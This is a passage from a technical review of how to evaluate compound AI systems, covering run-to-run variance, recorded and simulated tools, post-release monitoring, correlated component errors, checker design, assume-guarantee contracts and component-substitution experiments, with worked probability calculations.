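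Repeats matter more when the tasks are fixed. A developer who wants to know whether a new page reader does better on the same 100 tasks can ignore the first term, since both versions face the same tasks. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.09/100}$, or 0.042, with one run each, and 0.019 with five runs each. These figures apply only to those 100 tasks, and the benefit of the new reader could be larger or smaller on new ones.

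Some users also need a system that works every time. Two assistants can both average 80% if one has an 80% chance of success on every task and the other always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. But the first completes a task five times in a row only 33% of the time ($0.8^5$), while the second does so on 80% of tasks. This consistency is measured by pass^k, the chance of success on all $k$ attempts, which an evaluator can't calculate from one run per task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) follows earlier advice to report it for coding agents.

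A steady average can hide a lot of variation between runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of the same setup with the model GLM-5.1. The overall score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. But of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. A developer could start by reading the traces of those 16.

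Comparing systems on a single task also requires repeated runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), one biology task had a single-run reliability of 0.48, so about half of the variance in scores came from real differences between setups and the rest from chance. Averaging five runs raised reliability to 0.82.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove variation between runs. Suppose that at the normal temperature a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the variance between runs is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model is always right on questions where its chance was above one half and always wrong on the others. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is still 1/4,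 and repeating the run can no longer reduce any of it. The test would also measure the model at a setting that users don't get.

The formula assumes that runs are independent. If a fault at the provider lowers quality all afternoon, twenty runs that afternoon will produce similar scores that are all too low. Spreading repeats over several days gives a better idea of what users experience.

### Live, recorded, pinned and simulated tools

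An evaluator also has to decide how to supply the tool during a test. Each of the four usual methods keeps something constant but hides something else.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Live calls | Nothing | Whether a change in the score comes from the caller, the tool or the web |
| Recorded replies | The tool's reply to each recorded request | How the tool varies, how it has changed since, and how it answers new requests |
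| Pinned model version | The weights of the tool's model | What happens when users move to a newer version |
| Simulated replies | The simulator's model and instructions | How the real tool fails and what its actions change |

**Live calls** are the most realistic, but old results soon become impossible to reproduce. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (*StableToolBench*, 2024) rechecked the internet services behind ToolBench, a large set of tool-use tasks, and found that only 44.4% of calls to them succeeded. When they repeated earlier experiments with the same models, every method scored lower than its published result, which a reader could have mistaken for a decline in the models.

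Recorded replies solve that problem if the caller repeats its requests, but Yagubyan's results suggest that it often won't. The system in *Firefly* has a language model compare each new request with the recorded ones. If the model judges that the new request means the same as a recorded one, for instance because they differ only in a plural, the caller gets the recorded output. Otherwise, it gets an error. In the evaluation, 78.9% of the replies that reached the agent were exact copies of real outputs.

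This matching is risky with a page reader. "How many loans were there in 2024 and 2025?" and "How did loans change between 2024 and 2025?" look similar, but a good reader might mention the footnote only in answer to the second. If the matching model treats them as the same question, the test can't reveal that the caller's wording matters. Using a single recording also hides how much the tool's replies vary between runs. Evaluators can keep some of that variation by recording several replies to each request and returning one at random.

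Recordings also help to show how much of the variation comes from the tool. Suppose runs of the same task have a standard deviation of 0.3 with the live page reader and 0.2 with one fixed reply to each request. The variances are 0.09 and 0.04, so the page reader accounts for roughly 0.05, a little over half of the total. This is an estimate, since varying replies can also make the caller behave more erratically. A later section covers experiments that change several components together.

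**Pinning a model version** means requesting a specific dated release instead of a name that the provider can reassign to another release. A tool with a pinned model can still answer new requests, and its output still varies naturally between runs. Everything else can still change, including the web page, the tool's prompt and the provider's infrastructure. Both of Anthropic's incidents could have affected a tool with a pinned model. If the tool reads web pages, evaluators can also save a copy of each page, so that the remaining variation comes mostly from the model itself and the systems that run it.

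Simulated replies come from another language model that stands in for the tool. ToolEmu, an early system from 2023, used GPT-4 this way to look for dangerous behaviour by agents without building the tools or risking real harm. StableToolBench's server first looked for a recorded reply, then tried the real service, and used GPT-4 Turbo to generate a reply only if both failed. The prompt included the service's documentation and up to five real examples.

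Later studies found that such simulations can be poor, especially when the real tool would have failed. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared simulated replies with real ones using BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 100. They trained a much smaller model than GPT-4o on about 95,000 requests and replies. For services outside that training data, the smaller model scored 36 on successful calls and 90 on failed ones, while GPT-4o scored 13 and 11. Simulators without this training tended to do badly on failures, so an agent tested with them gets little practice with the errors it will face in real use.

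*MCP-Persona* (2026), which simulates personal apps with code instead of a model, reports the same weakness. Simulations written from documentation alone returned generic error messages. Adding information about how the real tools behaved made the replies roughly three times as similar to those of the real tools. That check used only 50 real traces from one workplace app.

Tools that change data are harder still to simulate. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a tool's code, its current data and a call, and asked them to predict the reply and any changes to the data. The models predicted the resulting data correctly at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. However, one wrong field counted as a failure, some fields held timestamps that no model could know without running the code, and the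 models worked without extended reasoning.

The simulated replies often did not reveal these errors. When a call should have made at least three changes and the predicted data was wrong, four of the models still produced exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. An agent that received one of these replies would have no reason to suspect that the simulated database was now wrong.

These studies simulated ordinary tools and don't address whether one language model can imitate another's typical omissions and mistakes. There is little reason to simulate a page reader, because the evaluator can run the real one on saved pages. Simulation makes more sense for a subagent that sends emails or spends money, though a test copy of the email or payment system would be more accurate.

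Saved pages and a pinned model suit comparisons between two versions of the caller, but evaluators also need a smaller set of live tests to detect changes that the fixed test can't include.

### Monitoring after release

A system can pass all of these tests and still get worse after release when one of its parts changes. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a set of workshop slides based on 150 production incidents, describes a system that searched a collection of documents and had a language model answer from what it found. The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.82 to 0.59 while every component's health check passed, and no one noticed for 11 days.

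A rebuild of the search index caused the language model to write confident wrong answers. The index represented each document as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the search compared those numbers to find relevant documents. The rebuild changed how the system scaled the numbers, which shifted the similarity scores, so the search returned many irrelevant documents. The model then based its answers on them. Nothing crashed or slowed down, so dashboards that tracked delays and error rates showed no problem.

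The case is believable and shows that this kind of failure can happen, but the slides' general claims go well beyond their evidence. The six slides don't explain how Paul and Nandy chose the 150 incidents, name the systems or give the number of incidents of each type. The incidents came from open-source projects and anonymous companies, and the ones that people write up may not be typical. Paul and Nandy conclude that compound systems fail "at boundaries between components, not within them", but three of their five categories are retrieval failures, generation failures and tool failures, which sound like failures within components. They also report that various safeguards reduced problems by 64% to 92%, but give no sample sizes or margins of error.

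A component test with real questions and known relevant documents might have caught the bad index on the first day, if someone had run it after the rebuild. A health check measures only whether a component is running and how fast it responds. Monitoring therefore needs to cover the content of replies as well as speed and errors. Prasad describes central monitoring on Salesforce's platform that tracks request rates, delays and errors for each model, which are the kinds of figures that stayed normal in this case.

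A developer can check content by running a fixed set of tasks through the live system every day. With 100 tasks and a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two days has a standard error of about 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A fall of 23 percentage points in the success rate would therefore be obvious the next morning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 1,570 runs before the change and as many after it, which means 16 days of runs on each side.

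Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits this arithmetic. It began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The instruction to write shorter responses had passed several weeks of internal testing, but the 3% drop appeared only when the company ran a broader set of evaluations. The bug that cleared Claude's reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so an automated test that starts a new session each time would never trigger it. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to release riskier changes gradually.

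Daily tasks must also use the live version of any part that might change. A test that uses saved search results can't detect a broken index, and one that uses recorded replies can't detect a new model behind the page reader. Yagubyan suggests a cheaper monitor that compares the first two tool calls of each run with a reference run, which could reveal a change in the caller. But if the page reader starts leaving out footnotes, the caller will probably make the same calls, so the developer also needs to send the reader some saved pages with known answers each day. When the reader's score on those pages falls, logged model names, prompt versions and system fingerprints help narrow down what changed.

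## Predicting system accuracy from component accuracy

A developer who has tested every component separately would like to know how well the whole system will do. The usual calculation multiplies the accuracies. If a task takes ten steps and each step is right 90% of the time, then

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

and the system should succeed on about 35% of tasks. *GraphFlow* (2026) applies the same rule to a measured rate. In a clinical setting, 97.08% of calls at the boundaries between workflow steps succeeded, which implies about 86% success for five such calls and 74% for ten. The paper adds that real rates can be better or worse, because one outage can cause several failures and because retries or people can fix some of them.

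The product rule depends on four assumptions:

- Errors are independent, so a failure at one step doesn't make a failure at another more or less likely.
- Nothing recovers. One wrong step ruins the run.
- The components get the same kinds of inputs in the system as in their tests, with no input shift.
- Correct steps always add up to a correct result.

### Shared difficulty

Web pages that are long, badly laid out or ambiguous are likely to be hard for both the page reader and the claim checker. Let $p_A$ be the chance that component A succeeds on a particular task, and $p_B$ the chance that component B does. Both vary from task to task. If the components' errors are independent on any given task, both components succeed with probability $p_A p_B$. The system's success rate is then the average of this product over all tasks, $E[p_A p_B]$.

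The covariance of the two chances measures whether they tend to be high on the same tasks:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(p_A, p_B) = E\bigl[(p_A - E[p_A])(p_B - E[p_B])\bigr] = E[p_A p_B] - E[p_A]E[p_B]$$

Rearranging gives

$$E[p_A p_B] = E[p_A]\,E[p_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(p_A, p_B)$$

The first term on the right is the product rule. The second term is positive when the same tasks are hard for both components, and the product rule then underestimates the system's accuracy.

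With ten steps the difference can be large. In each row below, a step is right 90% of the time on average.

| How accuracy varies between tasks | Calculation | System success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% per step on every task | $0.9^{10}$ | 35% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | $(1 + 0.8^{10})/2$ | 55% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | $0.9$ | 90% |

The gap widens as tasks get longer. At fifty steps, the product rule predicts 0.5% success, but the system in the second row still succeeds on half of its tasks, because it never fails on the easy ones.

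There is an exact formula that works whether or not errors are independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it as a product of conditional probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{all } T \text{ steps right}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{step } t \text{ right} \mid \text{all earlier steps right})$$

In the half-easy example, the first factor is 90%, but the tenth is 97.6%. By then most of the hard tasks have failed, so the runs still free of errors are mostly on easy tasks. A component test on a representative sample of all tasks gives 90% for every step, so it doesn't measure this increase.

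When failures bunch together in fewer runs but their average number stays the same, more runs have no failures, so positively correlated errors raise success above the product rule. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) correctly states in its appendix that correlation makes the number of failed steps vary more between runs, but wrongly concludes that this pushes success below the product rule. If two steps are each right 90% of the time and always fail together, both succeed in 90% of runs, whereas the paper's formula gives an upper limit of about 75%.

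### Bounds without independence

A developer who knows only the component accuracies $p_1, \dots, p_n$ can still put limits on the system's success rate:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)\Bigr) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{all right}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

System accuracy is lowest when no two components fail on the same task, because each error then spoils a different run and the system's error rate is the sum of its components' error rates. It can't be higher than the accuracy of the least accurate component, because the system fails whenever that component does.

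Ten components that are each 90% accurate can give a system success rate anywhere from 0 to 90%. If each component fails on a different tenth of the tasks, every task fails. If they all fail on the same tenth, 90% of tasks succeed. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that each succeed half the time, depending on the same coin flip. The product rule predicts a 25% success rate, but the system succeeds 50% of the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

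The range is much narrower when components are accurate. Ten components that are each 99% accurate give a system accuracy between 90% and 99%, and the product rule's 90.4% is close to the bottom of that range. Dependence between errors matters most when components fail often or the system has many components.

### A test on chains of API tasks

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the product rule directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They generated small simulated worlds in which an agent has to repair failed requests to web services, for example by renewing an expired login token. Each subtask appears both alone and in a chain of up to 20. Nineteen models tried every task five times. For each model and world, the researchers multiplied the success rates on the single subtasks and compared the product with the success rate on the chain.

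For chains of two subtasks, the rule's prediction and the models' accuracy were both about 84%. For chains of 20, the rule predicted 41.4% and the models achieved 74.4%. These figures exclude worlds with chains that no model ever passed.

Wan and colleagues give two possible reasons for the gap. One is shared difficulty, since a model that handles the early subtasks in a world tends to handle the later ones too. The other is the grading. A chain's score depends only on the last subtask and the earlier ones it needs, so an agent can succeed without getting every subtask right. Successful runs on 20-subtask chains made a median of only 14 tool calls, which suggests that agents skipped some subtasks. If so, the product rule counts possible failures on subtasks the agents never attempted. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, so the 33-point gap doesn't measure how strongly errors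 are correlated.

The failures were also concentrated in two of the nine worlds. Based on the published counts, models passed about 92% of the 20-subtask runs in the other seven worlds, but only 18% in one of these two and 4% in the other. In almost every failed run in those two worlds, the model had put the simulated system into the right state and then given a wrong or incomplete final answer. Even the close match at two subtasks was partly luck, because large errors for individual worlds cancelled out. A developer whose users' tasks resembled either of those two worlds would have learned little from the predicted average or the actual one.

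### Errors that a later step repairs

The bounds hold without independence, but they still require that a wrong step ruins the run. The GPT-4 planning experiment described earlier exceeded the upper bound because revision raised the share of valid plans from 40% to 88%.

Errors can also cancel. Suppose the library reports its loans in thousands, but the page reader overlooks this and returns 412 and 463.5. Both figures are too low by a factor of 1,000, but the calculated rise is still 12.5%.

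Retries are the most common kind of repair. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the simplest formula. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$ and the system can make $r$ attempts, the step succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^r$. Two attempts would raise a step's success rate from 90% to 99%, and ten such steps would all succeed about 90% of the time. The formula assumes that the system detects every failed attempt, which is true of timeouts but not of silent errors.

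Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, allow for an imperfect check. In their procedure, a system generates a result, checks it, keeps the first one that passes and gives up after $R$ rejections. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the check rejects an attempt, and $\alpha$ the share of accepted results that are wrong. Over $N$ steps,

$$\Pr(\text{every accepted result is right}) \ge \bigl[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\bigr]^N$$

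Suppose each attempt is right 90% of the time, and the check accepts 90% of right results and 20% of wrong ones. It then accepts 83% of all attempts, and 2.4% of the accepted results are wrong. With three attempts per step, a ten-step run succeeds at least 75% of the time, compared with 35% without the check. Unlimited attempts would raise this only to 78%, because retries make the system less likely to run out of attempts but don't correct wrong results that the check accepts. To guarantee 90% success over ten steps by this formula, no more than about 1% of accepted results may be wrong.

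The formula does not require the steps to be independent, but $\rho$ and $\alpha$ must be upper limits that hold at every point an error-free run can reach, including the hardest, so averages from a component test aren't enough. The true success rate can be higher than the bound if a later step repairs an error that the check missed.

An agent that has just made a mistake may be worse at the next step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This drop matters a great deal in a system that relies on recovery, but it wouldn't affect the success rate of a system that can't recover, since those runs would already be lost. Some of the drop probably occurs because failed edits are more common on hard tasks. The paper also cites an experiment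 that avoids this problem by inserting wrong outputs into a model's history, which lowered its later accuracy.

### Correct parts that make a wrong whole

The lower bound can fail as well. In the library example, the totals and the arithmetic were right, but the answer was still misleading.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied errors like this in small models trained on answers assembled from their own answers to easier problems. In the addition task, the procedure splits the numbers into blocks. To add 1160 and 2245, the model correctly answers 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, but joining these gives 33105 instead of 3405 because the joining rule ignores the carry. When the researchers trained on all the assembled answers, accuracy improved for a while and then fell. Removing the sums with a carry between blocks restored the gains.

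Their analysis compares the error of an assembled answer with the error of a direct one. An assembled answer is more reliable if

$$\text{component error} + \text{composition error} < \text{direct error}$$

where composition error comes from combining correct answers in a way that gives a wrong result. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is a useful test for a developer who is deciding whether to split a task among several tools or give it all to one model. Component tests measure only the first term. To estimate the second, the developer can give the system correct component answers, written by people, and count how often the final result is still wrong.

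Component accuracy strongly affected system accuracy in these experiments. In one, models learned to find routes through a series of rooms. A model that started with 79.9% accuracy on single rooms ended with 19.4% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 99.4% ended with 80.9%. Each model trained on its own assembled answers for twelve rounds, so its mistakes had more chances to build up than in a fixed system.

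Shin and colleagues also found a failure that better components can't fix. The models had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, and the procedure picked the longer of the two runs found in the halves, so its answer never included the whole of a run that crossed the middle. When such a run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half, accuracy was close to zero. A page reader that answers only the literal question has a similar limit, because the caller can't reconstruct the footnote from two totals, however accurate they are.

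### How similar different models' mistakes are

The size of the covariance term depends on whether models tend to fail on the same inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
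|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, on Hugging Face, between models with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Choosing a checker from another provider therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

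This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question. Random guessing is also a low standard, because both people and models choose some wrong options more often than others.

*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine several language models that sort text into two classes. The method assumes that the models' answers to any given prompt are independent. To test this, the researchers had eight classifiers judge the same 20 prompts from a safety dataset, 100 times each. Within a prompt, the correlations between two classifiers' answers were between −0.10 and 0.15, and only one of the 20 prompts failed a test of independence, about as many as chance would produce. But when the researchers pooled all the prompts, correlations reached 0.69.

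Both results can be true, because the covariance of two classifiers' answers $X_A$ and $X_B$ has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_A, X_B) = E\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(X_A, X_B \mid \text{prompt})\bigr] + \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(E[X_A \mid \text{prompt}],\, E[X_B \mid \text{prompt}]\bigr)$$

The first part covers the randomness in repeated answers to one prompt, and it is close to zero because each call chooses its words independently. The second part covers differences between prompts, and it is large when the same prompts push both classifiers toward the same answer. The second part is the same term as in the ten-step example, where errors were independent within each task but the hard tasks were hard for every component.

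The 0.69 correlation is between the classifiers' answers, not their errors. Two perfect classifiers would have a correlation of 1 across prompts because both would label the same texts unsafe. Kim and colleagues' results are better evidence that models share mistakes. The experiment that produced the 0.69 figure also used separate calls, so no classifier could read another's answer. In an agent, later steps take earlier outputs as input, so even errors on a single task may not be independent.

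### A checker that runs on the same model

When the same tasks are hard for every component, a system that needs all of them to be right succeeds more often than it would if their errors were independent. But a system in which one component checks another succeeds less often, because the checker is least accurate on the tasks where the other component makes the most mistakes.

Let $w$ be the chance that the page reader gives a wrong reply about a page, and $a$ the chance that the checker accepts a wrong reply about that page. If the two are independent for any one page, the share of all replies that are wrong and get through is

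$$E[wa] = E[w]\,E[a] + \operatorname{Cov}(w, a)$$

Suppose one page in ten is hard for both.

| Pages | Reader is wrong | Checker accepts a wrong reply | Wrong reply gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (10% of pages) | 55% | 55% | 30.25% |
| Other (90% of pages) | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 3.25% |

A component test that used one invented error per page would put the checker's false-acceptance rate at 10%. From that rate, the product rule predicts that 1% of replies will be wrong and get through. But the checker accepts 32.5% of the reader's actual errors, because more than half of them are on hard pages, so the true figure is more than three times as high.

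Running the same checker again helps less than it seems to. If a reply has to pass three checks and their errors are independent, only 0.01% of replies will be wrong and get through. In this example, 0.9% do. Khalaf and colleagues found the same pattern. Extra calls to the same models improved accuracy on prompts that the models usually got right, but tended to reinforce the error on prompts where most calls were wrong.

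Kim and colleagues tested a setup close to a checker, in which one model graded others by comparing their answers with its own. The grading model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

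A developer should therefore choose a checker for how well it catches this reader's mistakes, and overall accuracy may be a poor guide to that. Khalaf and colleagues show that the value of adding a classifier depends on how much information it adds about the right answer beyond what the existing ones provide. On four tasks, they added classifiers in order of this extra information, and two or three did as well as the full set. Adding the most accurate ones first gave worse results. The extra information can also come from ordinary code that searches the page text for the reader's quotations. This check doesn't share the reader's weaknesses, although it can't detect an omission.

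### Combining contracts

Contracts offer a way to reason about a whole system without assuming independence. Suppose the caller breaks a tool's assumption about the request with probability $d$. When the caller meets the assumption, the tool breaks its promise about the reply with probability $e$. The exchange can fail only if one of these things happens, so

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le d + (1-d)\,e \le d + e$$

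If 5% of requests to the page reader are outside its contract, and the reader violates the contract on 3% of the others, at most 8% of exchanges fail. The true rate may be lower, since a tool can give a good reply to a request outside its contract. The developer has to measure $e$ on real requests because of input shift.

In a chain of tools, the error rates add up. If each tool's promise guarantees that the next tool's assumption holds, the total error rate is at most $d + e_1 + \dots + e_n$, with $d$ counted only once. If the promises and assumptions don't match, every connection adds its own $d$.

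*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of three layers for agents whose mistakes could hurt people. Its example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. The first layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the rules, the second checks that the robot is certified for the conditions in the building, and the third controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. With assumed success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, the error rates add up to 23%, so the robot is safe at least 77% of the time. Multiplying the success rates would give 78.7%.

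They also give tighter formulas, but the worked numbers contain two mistakes. One formula, which adds back the cases in which two layers fail together, is supposed to be a lower bound. It gives 83.0%, above the 82.6% they calculate exactly from the same failure rates, because it overcounts the runs in which all three layers fail. A second exact formula multiplies conditional success rates and gives 85.7%. Two exact formulas for the same quantity must agree, so the assumed inputs can't all describe the same robot. Neither mistake affects the simple sum, which is also the only one of these formulas that needs just the three separate rates.

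In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) instead write contracts about the sequence of tool calls. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent gives refunds only within the authorised limit. Code turns each contract into a small program that can block a call during a run or check a trace afterwards. The program reports broken assumptions separately from broken guarantees. Xiao and colleagues don't attach probabilities to their contracts and call the work a first step toward combining them. But an evaluator could estimate $d$ and $e$ by running such programs over logged traces and counting the runs with a broken assumption, then the runs with a broken guarantee among the rest.

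The guarantees for database filters described earlier weaken when a program uses several filters. Each filter meets its precision and recall targets with probability at least $1-\delta$. The failure probabilities add as before, so two filters both meet their targets with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The program's recall can fall much further. Suppose 1,000 records meet the first condition and the user wants the 100 that also meet the second. A first filter with 95% recall may miss 50 of the 1,000, and all 50 could be among those 100. The program's recall could then be 50% or less, although each filter met its target. A developer who cares about the final result has to sample and test it.

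### Assumptions about free text

The assumption is usually the hardest part of such a contract. Code can check that the caller sent the page reader a public address and that the page is under the length limit, but it can't easily check that the question contains everything the page reader needs to know.

Xiao and colleagues allow only tests of the first kind, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls the agent has made. This keeps the verdicts reproducible, but the contract can't include assumptions about meaning. A developer could require a separate field for the purpose of each question. Code could then confirm that the field isn't empty, but not that its content is true or sufficient.

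A language model can also judge whether each request meets the assumption. The estimate of $d$ then depends on the judge's errors, and a judge that runs on the same model as the caller may overlook the details the caller left out.

Bensalem and colleagues suggest that a small violation of an assumption should weaken a promise in proportion, not cancel it. To apply this, the developer must measure how far a request is from an acceptable one. Such measures exist for speeds and distances, but they say nobody has a suitable one for the meaning of text. Similarity of wording is a poor substitute, because "Loans in 2025, including renewals" and "Loans in 2025, excluding renewals" differ by two letters but have different answers.

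Even a good estimate of $d$ can go out of date. In the experiment with book titles, GPT-5 often told its subagent what type of work to look for. If the contract assumes that this detail is right, GPT-5 broke the assumption in 7% of such requests about older books and 94% of those about books from 2026. With $e$ at 3%, the bound on failure rises from 10% to 97%. All of those requests would have passed a format check.

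## Replacing one component to see what the system does

Component scores don't reliably predict system accuracy, so a developer who wants to know how much a better page reader would help has to test it in the system. The usual method is *substitution*, in which the developer replaces one component with a different version, leaves the rest unchanged, reruns the same complete tasks and compares the results.

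The choice of replacement determines what the developer learns. If people write the page reader's replies, the result shows roughly how much a near-perfect reader could add. A stronger model shows how much accuracy the developer could gain today, and a weaker one shows how much they would lose by switching to a cheaper reader. Suppose the library assistant answers 70% of questions correctly with its current reader and 72% with replies written by people. Better page reading alone is then unlikely to add more than about two points, and the developer should look for improvements in other parts of the system.

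### The image-captioning experiment

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) used substitution to decide which part of a system to repair. Earlier researchers had replaced components with people to measure how much each component's flaws mattered. Nushi and colleagues instead had people correct each component's output to simulate repairs that engineers might make.

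Their system wrote captions for photographs in three stages:

1. A visual detector took the image and returned a list of words with confidence scores, from a vocabulary of 1,000 words.
2. A language model (a statistical model much simpler than today's) turned the words into the 500 most likely captions, without access to the image.
3. A reranker compared the captions with the image and picked one.

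Paid online workers rated the captions for 1,000 images, and a majority found 57.8% of the captions satisfactory. In other tasks, workers corrected one component's output. The researchers fed each correction back into the system, ran the remaining stages and had workers rate the new captions.

| Corrected component | What the workers did | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain | Cost of corrections |
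|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.8% | – | – |
| Visual detector | Added missing words and removed wrong ones | 68.0% | 18% | $450 |
| Language model | Removed captions that were badly written or described unlikely scenes | 59.3% | 3% | $900 |
| Reranker | Chose the best of its top ten captions | 73.6% | 27% | $250 |
| All three | All of the above | 86.9% | 50% | $1,600 |

The system's designers had expected improving the visual detector to help more than improving the reranker, but it did not. Correcting the language model cost the most. It also helped the least, because most captions with language mistakes had other problems too.

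The stages also limited one another. For 19.2% of the images, most workers found no suitable caption among the reranker's top ten, so better reranking alone could have produced satisfactory captions for at most about 81%. With all three corrections, the system produced satisfactory captions for 86.9%, because the earlier corrections gave the reranker better captions to choose from.

These gains estimate what near-perfect components would add, but they don't show how hard such components would be to build. The comparison may also favour the reranker. People corrected it by choosing the final caption, so no later stage could spoil their choice, and they probably had similar tastes to the people who rated the captions.

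### A correction that made the caption worse

One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses. The visual detector wrongly included "computer" in its list of words, and the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". After workers removed that word, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. There was no person in the picture, but the language model added one because it had rated a bear in glasses as unlikely.

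Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, point out that the correction had also raised the detector's score for "glasses" from 0.63 to 1.0, which probably pushed the system toward captions that mentioned glasses. They contrast the captioning system with tax software, where a rule determines the right output of each part of the calculation, so fixing a bug can expose other bugs but shouldn't make a correct return wrong. No such rule determines the right list of words for a photograph. A later component may even have learned to compensate for an earlier one's usual mistakes, in which case correcting the earlier component can do harm.

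They compare such failures to *feature interactions*, a problem already known to software engineers. Call forwarding and call waiting each work on their own, but they conflict when a call arrives on a busy line, because both are supposed to handle it. Similarly, one blog plugin replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast and another turns ":]" into a smiley face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it breaks the weather tag. Each plugin passes its own tests, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of plugins.

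The same thing could happen to the research assistant. Suppose the old page reader added a pointless warning to every reply, so the developer told the caller to ignore the reader's warnings. A new reader that warns only about real problems, such as the library's changed definition of a loan, would do better in a component test, but the caller would still ignore its warnings.

### The assumption that better parts make a better system

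A popular approach to improving these systems assumes that such cases are rare. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, studied which language model to use for each component of a fixed system. With ten models and six components there are a million possible assignments, far too many to test. Their method, LLMSelector, avoids most of the search by assuming that the system's performance rises with each component's performance:

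$$p(f, z) = h\bigl(p_1(f,z), \dots, p_L(f,z)\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is an assignment of models to the $L$ components, $z$ is a task, $p_i$ is the performance of component $i$ on that task, and $h$ increases with each $p_i$. The analysis needs two further conditions:

- The ranking of models for a component stays the same whichever models the other components use.
- A model that improves one component doesn't make any other component worse.

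If all this holds and each task has a single best assignment, a developer can find the best assignment for the training tasks by going through the components once and choosing the best model for each. This takes 60 trials instead of a million. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions don't always hold in practice. The teddy bear caption violates the second condition, because a better word list led to worse sentences.

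The method also needs a score for each component on each task, which developers rarely have. LLMSelector uses another language model, the "diagnoser", to judge each component based on the question, the right answer and all the components' inputs and outputs.

| Dataset | Best single model in every component | LLMSelector |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (predicting a program's output) | 89% | 95% |
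| CommonGenHard (writing with required concepts) | 75% | 84% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 21% | 28% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 65% | 70% |
| TableArithmetic | 30% | 100% |
| TableBias | 44% | 100% |

The two largest gains come from artificial datasets. In TableArithmetic, the first component finds a question in a table of 200 entries and the second answers it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right question but got the answer wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly but often picked the wrong question. Using Claude to find the question and Gemini to answer it solved every task.

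This example also shows a weakness of plain substitution. When both components ran on GPT-4o mini, changing the model in either one alone did not improve the final result, because the other component still failed. A search that kept only changes that improved the final result therefore stopped there. LLMSelector continued because the diagnoser gave Claude credit for finding the right entry, even though the final answer was still wrong.

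### Stronger models that lower the result

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, tested how often a stronger model helps. They built an agent with four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, all running on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They then replaced Llama with another model in every possible combination of modules, 16 in all.

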